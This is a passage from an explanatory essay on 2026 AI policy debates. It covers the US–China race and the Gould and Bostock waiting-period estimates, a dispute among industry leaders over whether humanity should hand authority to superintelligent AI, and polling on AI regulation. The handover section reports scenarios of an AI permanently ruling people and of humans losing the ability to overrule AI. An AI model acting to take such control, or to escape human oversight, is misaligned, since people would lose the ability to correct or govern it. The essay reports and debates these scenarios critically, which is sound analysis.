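The first premise holds only if the winner can control what it builds. If an American company lost control of a superintelligent system, the United States would gain nothing from having built it first. So the more people fear a runaway loop, the less reason they have to want to win the race to start one.

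The second and third premises depend on numbers. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days. American companies would then keep about eight weeks of a six-month lead, but lose all of a three-month lead. These figures assume that Chinese companies carry on at the same speed, though those companies would probably slow down a little because they learn from American models and research. Many of the proposed rules, such as incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, would hardly slow anyone, so the argument doesn't count against them.

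Amodei accepts much of the argument, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he concludes that the United States should slow down carefully, keep its export controls and seek an agreement with China on safety. If the controls hold China back, American companies can use part of their lead to work on safety. This position is more consistent than using China as a reason to reject every limit, though it fails if China gets around the controls or the lead is already small.

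The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to always remain under human control. The following month, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this.

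None of this limits how either country develops AI. The nuclear statement calls for human control over only one kind of decision, and a hotline is useful mostly after something has gone wrong. Still, the Chinese Communist Party guards its power closely and has its own reasons not to build AI it can't control. An agreement might fail because of verification, since counting a company's research compute is difficult even when the company is in California and inspectors have a legal right to enter. And if both governments kept their promises, officials whom Chinese voters cannot remove would control Chinese AI.

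The last premise is partly a judgement about values. Someone who thinks unregulated AI has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe can reasonably fear a Chinese lead more. If the chance were one in five, racing would be hard to defend unless the rules did almost nothing to reduce the risk.

### Should people hand decisions to AI?

In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry argued openly over whether humans should keep control at all. In October Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. He said people in the industry agree on this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*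 (2026). He published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation that fits Ball's account. A man who builds AI at a large company told her that an AI would end up ruling people permanently, and that he hoped it would be benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. His greatest fear was that everyone would die.

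*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) cites unnamed sources who described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the argument that once statistics show self-driving cars make fewer fatal mistakes than people, anyone who insists on driving is choosing to endanger others. This reasoning is strong where people can measure the results. In some medical studies, for example, AI alone diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors who used it.

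Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei told the New York Times that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to human scientists, and described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

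Other executives had already spoken against the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that "it's absurd to suggest" he believes people should surrender their free will to AI. He said AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable to let it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".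 *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with that criticism.

Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit his distinction because they concern particular tasks. His remark about AI distributing resources does not, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. However, he offered it only as a possibility and suggested that the system could draw on human values.

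The distinction also weakens as AI takes on more tasks. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". People would never have voted to put AI in charge of finance or science, but they would no longer understand either field well enough to overrule the AI. AI research is the hardest case. Designing the next model is a task, yet whoever does it influences how every later system will behave. Amodei makes an exception here and wants meaningful human supervision of AI that builds other AI.

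On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even with a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They therefore disagree with anyone who thinks a well-aligned system could safely take charge. But they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the proposal's effect depends largely on where they would put the limit and who would enforce it.

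### What the public wants

Polls show more clearly that Americans want AI rules than who they think should make them. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. Castro reports that more recent polls also found broad support for greater oversight. She also cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. The answers about data centres show hostility to the industry, but they are weak evidence about who people want to control AI, because people can object to noise and higher bills no matter who governs the models.

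In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Pew conducted the survey before the Hugging Face attack and the government's dispute with Anthropic, neither of which is likely to have raised confidence much. People who distrust both companies and the government would have good reason to want evaluators whom the company cannot dismiss and judges who can overrule the regulator.
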